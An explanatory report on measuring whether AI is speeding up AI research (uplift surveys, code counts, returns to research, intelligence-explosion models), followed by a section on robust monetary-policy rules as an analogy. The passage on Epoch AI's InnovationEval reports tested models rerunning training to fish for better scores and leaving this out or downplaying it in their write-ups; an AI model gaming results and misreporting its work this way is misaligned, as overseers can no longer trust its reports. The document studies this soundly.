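Another way to judge AI's contribution is to start with uplift, which is how many times more productive AI makes its users. The simplest way to estimate uplift is to ask them. Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people about Claude Opus 4.5, and they reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3, according to a post that wunan quotes. In March 2026, the median in Anthropic's survey was 4. By the autumn, staff were informally reporting about 12, according to Cotra.

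On one reading in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an uplift of 4 means that Anthropic would be just as well off if its staff had no AI but worked four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research considers such a large effect very unlikely.

People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they wanted to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

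From August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI seemed to cut task times by 18% for the original group and by 4% for the new one, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. These figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

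One developer in a trial of AI's effect on speed avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that take two hours with or without AI. Doing all ten takes 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves out the large task, the trial finds no saving. As AI improves, more people will hold back the tasks where it helps most, so this kind of trial becomes less reliable as the effect grows.

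Saving time is also different from producing more value. With AI, a researcher can build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but without AI they might never have built it, because the project did not need it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about changes in both their speed and the value of their work. The median reported increase was 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on how the question was worded.

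Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more; METR could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

Comparing the same people's answers over time would avoid some of these problems. If they always overstate their uplift by half, an increase from 3 to 6 still means their true uplift doubled. METR's respondents put their uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 a year later, and expected 2.5 in March 2027. But they gave the 2025 figure from memory, and most of them did not have the unreleased models that Anthropic's staff use.

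### What eight times as much code implies

Counts of code don't rely on anyone's opinion. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reports the eightfold rise in merged code but says it is almost certainly an overstatement of the true gain in productivity. Kwa's argument converts it into an estimate of uplift:

uplift = M^β

M is how many times more code a researcher produces, and β is the share of working time researchers spent coding before AI. If researchers spent half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, uplift is √8, or 2.83.

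This formula assumes that researchers still spend the same share of their time coding, but the result hardly changes if they don't. If they now spend only 17% of their time coding, they must be writing code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much, and they have gained a lot of time for other work. If they spend 83%, they are writing code only 4.8 times as fast, but they are choosing to do more of it because it has become more useful. Kwa calculates an uplift of 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second.

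The quality of the code is a bigger problem. In METR's first trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing by 1.8 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with the most important code, uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may write code because AI has made it fun, or build tools that add little to their research. METR's *Notes* also warn that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a common benchmark's tests.

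Other considerations point towards a higher uplift. If AI also makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the estimated uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is 2.5, which is more than most of METR's respondents reported but much less than the informal figure of 12 from Anthropic.

### Converting uplift into overall pace

Making researchers four times as productive speeds up AI progress by less than a factor of four, because they still have to wait for experiments and part of the progress comes from training larger models.

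Suppose a company's index gained 15 points a year before AI helped much, 6 from growth in training compute and 9 from better methods. AI then makes its researchers four times as productive, while its computing power grows as before.

1. If labour and experiments matter equally to research, as Cotra assumes for simplicity, research becomes √4, or 2, times as fast.
2. Better methods now add 18 points a year instead of 9.
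3. Growth in training compute still adds 6 points, so the total is 24, or 1.6 times the old pace.

To double the total to 30 points, better methods would have to add 24, which is 2.67 times as many as before. That requires an uplift of 2.67², or 7.1. Cotra's range is 4 to 9. The general formula for this example is:

overall pace = 0.4 + 0.6 × √uplift

| Estimate of uplift | Uplift | Overall pace |
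|---|---|---|
| Low end of METR's survey | 1.4 | 1.1 times |
| High end of METR's survey | 2 | 1.25 times |
| Kwa's calculation from merged code | 2.83 | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's staff survey, March 2026 | 4 | 1.6 times |
| Uplift needed to double the pace | 7.1 | 2 times |
| Informal reports from Anthropic staff, autumn 2026 | 12 | 2.5 times |

We can use the same formula to check METR's assessment. If AI accounts for 80% of a speed-up of 1.9 times, AI's uplift should be about 5. At the lower end of METR's confidence interval, a speed-up of 1.5 times, the uplift should be about 2.8, which is what Kwa calculated from merged code. At the upper end, 2.8 times, it should be nearly 12, which is what some Anthropic staff reported. The uplift evidence is compatible with most of METR's range, so it does little to narrow it.

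The conversion from uplift to research speed is itself uncertain. Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which gives labour slightly more weight than computing power, to convert an uplift of 2.83 into research that is 1.77 times as fast. That figure leaves out the last step of the example, in which growth in training compute dilutes the gain. Cotra also thinks the uplift needed to sustain a doubled pace has risen to perhaps 10, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner.

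The difference between research pace and overall pace matters for any commitment based on a doubling, such as Anthropic's policy threshold. Someone who took an uplift of 2 as a doubling of progress would conclude far too early that the threshold had been met. By the time a company's overall pace had doubled, its researchers would already be about seven times as productive as before.

### Measuring the automation of research directly

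Companies could replace much of this inference with better records. In its survey, METR advises them to ask about the value of people's work instead of their speed, and to ask managers or staff who study productivity instead of the researchers. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative answer.

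Records of how researchers spend their time would help to test Kwa's calculation. If coding had fallen to a small share of their work while code output rose eightfold, coding must have become much faster, and other tasks would now be limiting the pace of research. Transcripts of work with AI agents are another source of evidence, and METR has tried using 5,305 of them from its own technical staff to set an upper limit on productivity gains.

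A company could measure AI's contribution more directly by logging whether a person or an AI agent found each improvement in its training methods. METR has done this for the public contest to train a small language model quickly. A company could also weight each improvement by the computing power it saves, to calculate AI's share of the gains in training efficiency. The log would still need rules for crediting shared work, such as when a person has an idea and an agent runs all the experiments.

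Experiments could avoid some of the self-selection that spoiled METR's second trial. A company could give a new internal model to a random half of its teams a month early and compare their results with those of the other teams, without asking anyone to give up AI. This would measure only the new model's benefit over the previous one, and a month may be too short for research results to appear. METR has considered assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but warns that this would detect effects less reliably and make recruitment harder.

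| Metric | What it would help to establish | How it could mislead | What a company would have to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' estimates of the value of work | Uplift across all tasks | Managers can't observe what would have happened without AI | Questions, sample size and full distribution of answers |
| Time spent on each activity | Which tasks still hold research back | People may record their time badly when several agents work at once | Time shares before and after AI tools arrived |
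| Credit for each improvement | AI's share of better methods | Shared work is hard to divide | Number and size of improvements, even if not their content |
| Spending on agents for research | How heavily researchers rely on AI | High spending can be wasteful | Spending compared with salaries and with experiments |
| Random early access to new models | The causal effect of one model | Teams share results, and the test is short | Design and results of the experiment |
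| Growth in training compute and staff | How much of a speed-up other inputs explain | Skill and chip quality change too | Growth rates for each area of training |

Spending on agents is already rising quickly. By dprkay's reading of a chart that OpenAI published, a researcher at the company's 90th percentile used $7,500 worth of tokens a day in mid-August 2026, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. These figures show heavy use, but they don't show what OpenAI got from it.

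A company could report most of these metrics without revealing how its training methods work. Anthropic already publishes its growth in merged code as a multiple of an earlier level, without disclosing the code or the number of lines. It could do the same for experiment compute, research staff and improvements found, though a rival might learn something even from growth rates. For more sensitive figures, an outside evaluator could check the exact numbers and publish a range.

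Such checks would also show when a public statement leaves out important detail. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. According to Brinsa, Anthropic privately estimated the speed-up at just under twofold and considered more than twofold plausible.

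## Judging whether the speed-up will feed itself

Even if AI is speeding up research, the pace may not keep rising. AI could double the speed of research and then leave it there, which would be stepped-up growth. Growth becomes self-accelerating only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to more than offset the added difficulty of finding the next one.

### The growth condition

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, express this as a formula, using an equation that economists developed to study innovation. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, or how much work AI can do with a fixed amount of computing power, and let R be research effort. Leaving out constants:

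growth rate of S = R^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ sets how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by 29% unless research effort rises.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. Now suppose that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S and the equation becomes:

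growth rate of S = S^λ × S^(−β) = S^(λ−β)

The ratio λ/β is the returns to software research, ρ. If ρ is above 1, the growth rate rises with S, and progress accelerates without any more people or chips. If ρ is below 1, progress slows down.

Analysts can estimate ρ before AI takes over the research. When efficiency grows at a constant rate, the growth in effort must be exactly offsetting the growing difficulty, which means that:

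ρ = growth rate of S / growth rate of R

For example, if research effort doubles every 12 months and efficiency doubles every 10, ρ is 1.2.

### Opposite outcomes from similar data

Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If β is 0.5 and ρ is 1.2, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If ρ is 0.8, each takes about 7% longer. The table shows how many times software efficiency has doubled in each case, assuming the first doubling takes four months when ρ is 1 and about four months in the other cases.

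| Time since AI took over the research | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.48 | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| 1 year | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 2 years | 5.2 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| 4 years | 9.0 | 12.0 | 23.5 |

If ρ stayed at 1.2, S would become infinite just before the end of the fifth year, so some physical limit would have to stop the process sooner. If ρ stayed at 0.8, S would take almost 14 years to double 20 times. Yet after six months S is only about 4% higher with ρ at 1.2 than at 0.8, and after a year the gap is 0.4 doublings. For comparison, a single reading of METR's time horizon has a standard error of about 0.6 doublings.

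A value of ρ below 1 would not guarantee a manageable pace either. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider a case where ρ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month because so many AI researchers are suddenly available. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but AI capacity still grows about 30-fold in the first year. That is roughly comparable to their estimate of recent growth from software and hardware combined, but this growth would start from AI that could already do all AI research.

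### Published estimates of ρ

Eth and Davidson collected estimates that Epoch AI had made for several fields, by comparing gains in efficiency with the number of researchers.

| Field | Central estimate of ρ |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

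Image recognition is probably the closest of these to current AI, and its estimate has a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raise their estimate for AI software to between 1 and 4, because these figures leave out improvements made after training and gains in what AI can do. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where computing power stops growing. Both adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to change the answer.

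Chan and colleagues use newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Only one of the three 90% intervals is entirely above 1, and the widest runs from 0.4 to 2.7. Averaging the central estimates of the exponents gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

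That timing depends on λ as well as ρ. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. With the same ρ and a λ of 1, reaching a tenfold pace would take about 23 months instead of 17. In the table's example, where ρ is 1.2 and β is 0.5, it would take about four and a half years.

The value of ρ, the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort, depends heavily on which estimate of efficiency growth is used. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that research effort, counting experiments as well as staff, has tripled each year. Published estimates of growth in software efficiency include 2.5-fold a year for pretraining large models, threefold for pretraining in general, and tenfold for all stages of development. The corresponding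 values of ρ are 0.8, 1.0 and 2.1. Analysts who agree about research effort could therefore still disagree about whether growth will accelerate.

### While people still do part of the research

The condition that ρ exceeds 1 applies once AI does all the research. Until then, better software adds less to research effort, so acceleration needs a higher ρ. Cunningham and colleagues, who include METR researchers and academic economists, split the feedback loop into three parts:

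ρ × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained as efficiency rises > 1

They take ρ to be 1. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that a model gains about 6.5 ECI points when training compute or software efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). For the speed-up to feed itself, each point must therefore add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

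To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and may have given engineers no benefit. If researchers' productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff survey suggests, each point added about 9%. This is below the threshold, so they conclude that acceleration was not yet self-sustaining.

Even 9% may be too high. If labour counts for half of research effort, as in the earlier conversion from uplift to pace, each point added only about 4%. But these figures are averages over more than a year, and the latest points probably added more than the first. The threshold is uncertain too. If software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, ρ is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%. The calculation is more useful for showing which quantities to track than for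 determining whether the loop has started.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be brief if AI improves only some parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Suppose the cost of developing a model is split equally between two processes, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total cost falls to 55% of its original level, so overall efficiency rises about 1.8-fold. Even making that process free would only double overall efficiency.

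AI agents are likely to help most where they can test ideas cheaply. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give the example of prompts and the software around a model. Pretraining is harder for agents because finding out whether a change works at full scale takes a long time and a lot of money. Rapid gains from better prompts and software would therefore be weak evidence that agents could sustain progress in pretraining.

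### The argument over computing power

Experiments need chips. Suppose again that labour and experiments matter equally, so research effort is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by experiments. If software efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers. What happens next depends on the cost of experiments:

- If experiments also become half as expensive, the company can run twice as many. Research effort doubles, and growth accelerates when ρ exceeds 1, as before.
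- If useful experiments have to grow along with the latest models, the saving disappears and the number of experiments stays the same. Research effort rises only by √2, and growth accelerates only when ρ exceeds 2.

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, from 1.2 to 1.9, all lie between those two thresholds. On these assumptions, whether AI progress would explode depends on the cost of experiments.

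The case for a bottleneck is that methods often behave differently in large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers use a lot of computing power and fairly small ones when they use little. Past estimates of ρ may also be too high, because they come from years when computing power was growing rapidly and each new scale made new improvements possible. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the computing power available for training. In that case, if a company stopped adding chips, its models would eventually stop improving, however good its algorithms became.

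Eth and Davidson reply that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. A large AI workforce could also check every experiment for bugs, stop unpromising ones early, and move to kinds of research that need less computing power. These replies are plausible, but they assume that AI researchers have good enough judgement to choose the right experiments, which is also in dispute.

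Past data can't separate the effects of labour and computing power because the two grew together. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to separate them using changes in relative prices, but the results were inconclusive. A company could learn more by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, although Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

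Computing power will probably keep growing, which makes acceleration more likely than in these examples. Better AI can also bring in more money for chips, but that loop is slower because companies have to build factories and data centres.

### How long each round of improvement takes

A better training method helps with further research only after a company has used it to train a model. If training takes months, even a very large AI workforce has to wait. Eth and Davidson answer that companies could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next training run. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each took 75% as long, they would fit into eight months.

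Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this can't continue indefinitely. The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, which allows S to become infinite at a finite date. If improvement comes in separate rounds of the feedback loop, that can happen only if the time each round takes, which Ord calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero fast enough. If no round can take less than a week, S can increase only 52 times in a year, and each increase is finite.

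Ord thinks that a minimum generation time is likely. If there is one, growth might accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, settle at a constant but much faster rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and later slow as AI approaches some other limit. In the terms used earlier, self-accelerating growth would turn into stepped-up growth. But Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

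A ρ above 1 over the past year is evidence that growth is accelerating now, but whether it will continue to accelerate depends on future values of ρ and future generation times. Ord therefore concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. These would be easier to measure than ρ, and a company whose rounds had stopped getting shorter would be less likely to keep accelerating.

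### Testing AI as an inventor of methods

All these models depend on how much AI can contribute to research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the most direct public test of this, Epoch AI's InnovationEval. Epoch AI chose a recent paper by human researchers on a training technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. It then asked two AI models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a technique that improved on the paper's starting point. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

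Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after correcting for steps outside the task and for how much Sol's method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models also overstated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned these reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. Owen and Bye point out that people would therefore have to check all of the models' research, which reduces the time it saves. If a company used such results without checking them, its count of AI discoveries would rise faster than its progress.

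Epoch AI then tested whether the models had fallen short only because they lacked the idea. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper during training, and in a separate run Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of them matched the original result, so the models were also poor at carrying out an idea. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the published method, while Fable 5.1 abandoned the method after several failed experiments.

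This is strong evidence that these models could not do the whole job of AI research, but it comes from only one task. Epoch AI also compared the models with a human project that had succeeded, and many human projects fail. In the public contest to train a small language model quickly, 82 improvements, nearly all by people, have made training 33 times as fast, but The Decoder reports that contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. A fairer comparison would give human teams the same problem and budget and count their failures too.

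Other evidence is more favourable to AI. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Anthropic also compared Claude's choices about what to do next in a research project with those of its staff. Mythos Preview chose better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from 2025. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. AI can speed up research a great deal by applying known methods, even if it produces no new ones. But if people still have to supply the new ideas, the number of people doing so will limit how far research can accelerate.

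### Forecasters who changed their minds

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress then accelerates dramatically. In February 2026 the group judged that real progress was slower than in its scenario, but by November it judged that progress was faster. Between the two judgements, Mythos scored above trend and METR found a speed-up at Anthropic.

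Forecasters should change their views when the evidence changes, but the reversal shows that a single comparison with a scenario is weak evidence. Progress can be faster than a scenario predicts without any feedback from AI. The comparison also can't yet test the scenario's central claim, about what happens after AI has taken over the research. Two people could agree that progress in 2026 was ahead of schedule and still expect opposite outcomes, because one thinks ρ is 1.2 and the other 0.8.

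Other forecasts also vary widely, partly because they answer different questions. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, while superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Eth and Davidson gave a 30–60% chance that software alone would cause an explosion once AI could do all AI research. Someone could accept the last two forecasts and still think an explosion before 2029 unlikely, because AI might become able to build a successor without ρ being high enough.

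Sceptics also point to limits outside AI laboratories. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI can create its own training data where a computer can check the answers, but in fields such as biology it may have to wait for real experiments. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and investors may not keep paying for ever larger data centres.

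Any of these limits could end an acceleration, but nobody knows how soon. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economics paper's authors review the possible bottlenecks, including data, computing power and skills that don't carry over to other work. They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are most uncertain about how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

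## Policy rules that stayed sound when the estimates were wrong

People may have to respond to AI before anyone knows whether its progress will keep accelerating. Central banks face a similar problem whenever they set interest rates, so economists have studied which policies do the least damage when the estimates behind them are wrong. They write each policy as a formula for the interest rate, called a rule, and run it in a model economy where the central bank makes realistic errors in its estimates.

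Much of this work compares level rules with difference rules. A level rule sets policy by how far an observed quantity is from an estimate of a hidden one, such as how far unemployment is from its natural rate. A difference rule adjusts policy in response to changes in the observed quantity, so it doesn't need that estimate.

### How an error passes through the Taylor rule

The Taylor rule is the best-known level rule. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, meant it as a guide, since policymakers can't in practice follow any formula mechanically. The version given earlier uses the output gap, but economists often use unemployment instead. If output 2% below potential goes with unemployment one point above its natural rate, the rule becomes:

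interest rate = r* + inflation + ½ × (inflation − target) − (unemployment − natural rate)

Suppose inflation is at its target of 2%, the neutral real interest rate (r*) is 2%, and unemployment is at its natural rate of 6%. The right interest rate is 4%, but the central bank will set it only if its estimates of r* and the natural rate of unemployment are correct.

| Central bank's estimates | r* | Natural rate of unemployment | Interest rate |
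|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| Natural rate of unemployment too low | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| r* too low | 1% | 6% | 3% |
| Both too low | 1% | 5% | 2% |

Each error shifts the interest rate by its full amount. Inflation then rises until it offsets the error, as it did with the misjudged output gap of the 1970s. It settles at 4% if one estimate stays one point too low, and at 6% if both do.

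These errors fade slowly. In US data, about 95% of an error in estimating the natural rate of unemployment remains one quarter later, so the error takes more than three years to halve. Errors can also be larger than one percentage point. Around 1970, many US economists put the natural rate at about 4%, while later estimates for that date are close to 6%.

### Removing the hidden quantities

Orphanides and Williams (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates*, put level rules and difference rules into one general formula:

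new rate = a × last rate + (1 − a) × (r* + inflation) + b × (inflation − target) − c × (unemployment − natural rate) − d × (change in unemployment)

The coefficient a sets how closely the new interest rate follows last quarter's. The other three set how strongly it responds to inflation (b), the level of unemployment (c) and the latest change in unemployment (d). In the Taylor rule, a and d are zero, b is ½ and c is 1.

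The formula contains two hidden quantities. It multiplies r* by 1 − a and the natural rate of unemployment by c. If a is 1 and c is 0, both disappear, which leaves the difference rule:

new rate = last rate + b × (inflation − target) − d × (change in unemployment)

In the earlier example, if the last interest rate was 4%, inflation is on target and unemployment is steady, the new interest rate is also 4%, whether the central bank thinks the natural rate of unemployment is 5% or 6%. The rule still needs an inflation target, but the central bank chooses that itself.

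Money and Banking's *Living with Uncertainty* reaches a similar rule by subtracting the previous period's Taylor rule from the current one. The natural rates cancel as long as they haven't changed much, leaving only the changes in inflation and unemployment. But this rule preserves any mistake in the starting interest rate. If that rate is one point too low, inflation still settles at 4%, as it does under the Taylor rule. Orphanides and Williams's rule avoids this by responding to the level of inflation, so the interest rate keeps changing until inflation is back on target.

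### Seven rules in a model economy

Orphanides and Williams tested these rules in a small model of the US economy, estimated from quarterly data for 1969–2002. In the model, inflation depends on expected inflation, last quarter's inflation and the gap between unemployment and its natural rate. Unemployment depends on its own recent and expected values and on how far the real interest rate is from r*. To estimate the model, they used professional forecasters' published predictions as the measure of expectations. In the simulations, people understand the economy and the central bank's rule, and base their expectations on both.

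They scored each rule by a loss, where lower is better:

loss = 0.2 × variance of inflation around its target + 0.8 × variance of unemployment around its natural rate + 0.05 × variance of changes in the interest rate

They then varied how badly the central bank misjudged the two natural rates. At error level 0, it knows both. At level 1, it uses the right statistical model and errs only because it lacks later data, typically by 0.66 points for the natural rate of unemployment and 1.44 points for r*. Levels 2 and 3 double and triple these errors. Level 2 is realistic for a central bank that uses the wrong statistical model, and level 3 also allows for badly estimated parameters.

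The next table gives the coefficients of seven rules. Its last two columns show how far inflation would settle above target if an estimate stayed one point too low. These figures are calculated with a formula from Janet Yellen's published comments on the paper.

| Rule | a | b | c | d | Inflation miss if r* is too low | Inflation miss if the natural rate of unemployment is too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
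| Taylor rule | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Taylor's revised rule | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Taylor-type rule, best at level 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 3.81 | 0 | 3.2 | 12.3 |
| Taylor-type rule, best at level 1 | 0 | 1.37 | 1.23 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| General rule, best at level 0 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 1.83 | 2.39 | 1.1 | 7.0 |
| General rule, best at level 1 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 5.39 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
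| Difference rule | 1 | 0.35 | 0 | 5.96 | 0 | 0 |

The rules designed for perfect knowledge respond strongly to the level of unemployment and weakly to inflation. In the simulations, this keeps losses low if the central bank knows the natural rate, but a small error in its estimate causes a large and lasting inflation miss, which raises losses.

| Rule | Loss at level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
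|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor rule | 1.84 | 3.73 | 8.85 | 17.18 |
| Taylor's revised rule | 1.64 | 4.32 | 11.89 | 24.36 |
| Taylor-type rule, best at level 0 | 1.54 | 11.11 | 38.94 | 85.05 |
| Taylor-type rule, best at level 1 | 2.02 | 2.56 | 3.01 | 3.76 |
| General rule, best at level 0 | 1.23 | 4.71 | 15.16 | 32.58 |
| General rule, best at level 1 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.71 |
| Difference rule | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

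Under the Taylor-type rule designed for perfect knowledge, the loss rises sevenfold from level 0 to level 1. Almost all of the increase comes from inflation, whose standard deviation rises from 2.05 to 7.15 points. The standard deviation of the unemployment gap rises only from 0.61 to 0.71.

The difference rule's loss is 19% above the lowest possible loss when the central bank knows both natural rates, and it stays the same however large the errors get. Even with no errors (level 0), the difference rule does slightly better than the best Taylor-type rule, because it changes the interest rate gradually. People expect each change to last, so long-term interest rates respond too, and a small change has a large effect.

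Orphanides and Williams also simulated something like the 1970s, in which both natural rates rose by 1.5 points over two and a half years and the central bank noticed only gradually. Under the Taylor rule, inflation peaked three points above target. Under the general rule designed for perfect knowledge, it peaked nearly seven points above target and was still almost three points above after seven years. Under the difference rule, inflation still rose at first but returned to target much sooner.

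### Why overconfidence costs more than caution

A central bank doesn't know how large its own errors are, so it may design its rule for the wrong error level. Orphanides and Williams found that underestimating the errors raises the loss far more than overestimating them. If the central bank uses the general rule designed for level 0 when the true level is 1, the loss is 4.71 instead of 1.40. If it uses the rule designed for level 1 when the true level is 0, the loss is 1.40 instead of 1.23.

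Suppose the central bank thinks there are either no errors (level 0) or level 1 errors. Under the earlier formula for weighing a miss against a false alarm, the cautious rule is better than the confident one once the probability of level 1 exceeds 0.17/(0.17 + 3.31), or about 5%.

The same asymmetry affects a central bank with an unbiased view of how large its errors may be. Orphanides and Williams considered a bank that thinks every error level from 0 to 2 is equally likely, for an average of 1. Its best rule is closer to the one for level 2 than to the one for level 1, because the largest errors cause most of the harm. The bank should therefore set policy as if its estimates were less accurate than it believes.

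### Smaller moves, best estimates and worst cases

The economist William Brainard gave a different argument for caution in 1967, based on uncertainty about what a policy will do. Suppose that unemployment is two points too high, and that each point of interest-rate cuts lowers it by either 0.5 or 1.5 points, with equal probability. On average, a two-point cut would remove the whole problem, but it would actually leave unemployment one point too high or one point too low, for an average squared error of 1. A cut of 1.6 points leaves it 1.2 points too high or 0.4 too low, which lowers the average squared error to 0.8. More generally, the best cut is:

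cut = gap × m / (m² + v)

Here m is the average effect of a one-point cut and v is the variance of that effect. The best cut gets smaller as the effect becomes more uncertain.

However, Money and Banking notes that stronger action may be safer when policymakers don't know how long a shock will last, or how their policy affects the trade-off between conflicting goals. Expectations can also make a weak response dangerous. In *Robust Monetary Policy with Imperfect Knowledge*, Orphanides and Williams (2007) modelled a public that doesn't know how the economy works and keeps updating its forecasts from recent data. If the central bank in this model responds weakly to a rise in inflation, people come to expect more inflation, which makes the rise last longer.

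In that model, when errors about the natural rates were larger, the best Taylor-type rule responded less to the unemployment gap and more to inflation. From the case with no errors to the case with the largest, the best response to the unemployment gap halved from 1.20 to 0.60, while the best response to inflation rose from 0.77 to 1.24. Because the central bank could observe inflation but not the gap, it did better by relying more on inflation.

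Another approach is to act on the best estimate as if it were certain. Under standard assumptions this is optimal, because the best estimate already allows for noise. Suppose a central bank is trying to measure a hidden gap that typically varies by 2 points, and the measurement error is also typically 2 points. The best estimate gives the measurement a weight of 2²/(2² + 2²), or one half, so if the measured gap is 4 points, the bank should act as if the gap were 2.

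That result depends on knowing how large the measurement error is. If its typical size is equally likely to be 1 or 3 points, the average is still 2, but the average variance rises from 4 to 5. The best weight falls to 4/(4 + 5), and the central bank should act on a gap of about 1.8. Williams (2004), in *Robust Estimation and Monetary Policy with Unobserved Structural Change*, tested the approach in an economy where the central bank did not know whether the natural rates drifted or switched between two regimes. The central bank performed poorly when it treated its best estimate as certain, especially on inflation. It did better when it estimated the natural rates by simply averaging past data, with gradually less weight on older data, and responded only mildly to the resulting gap.

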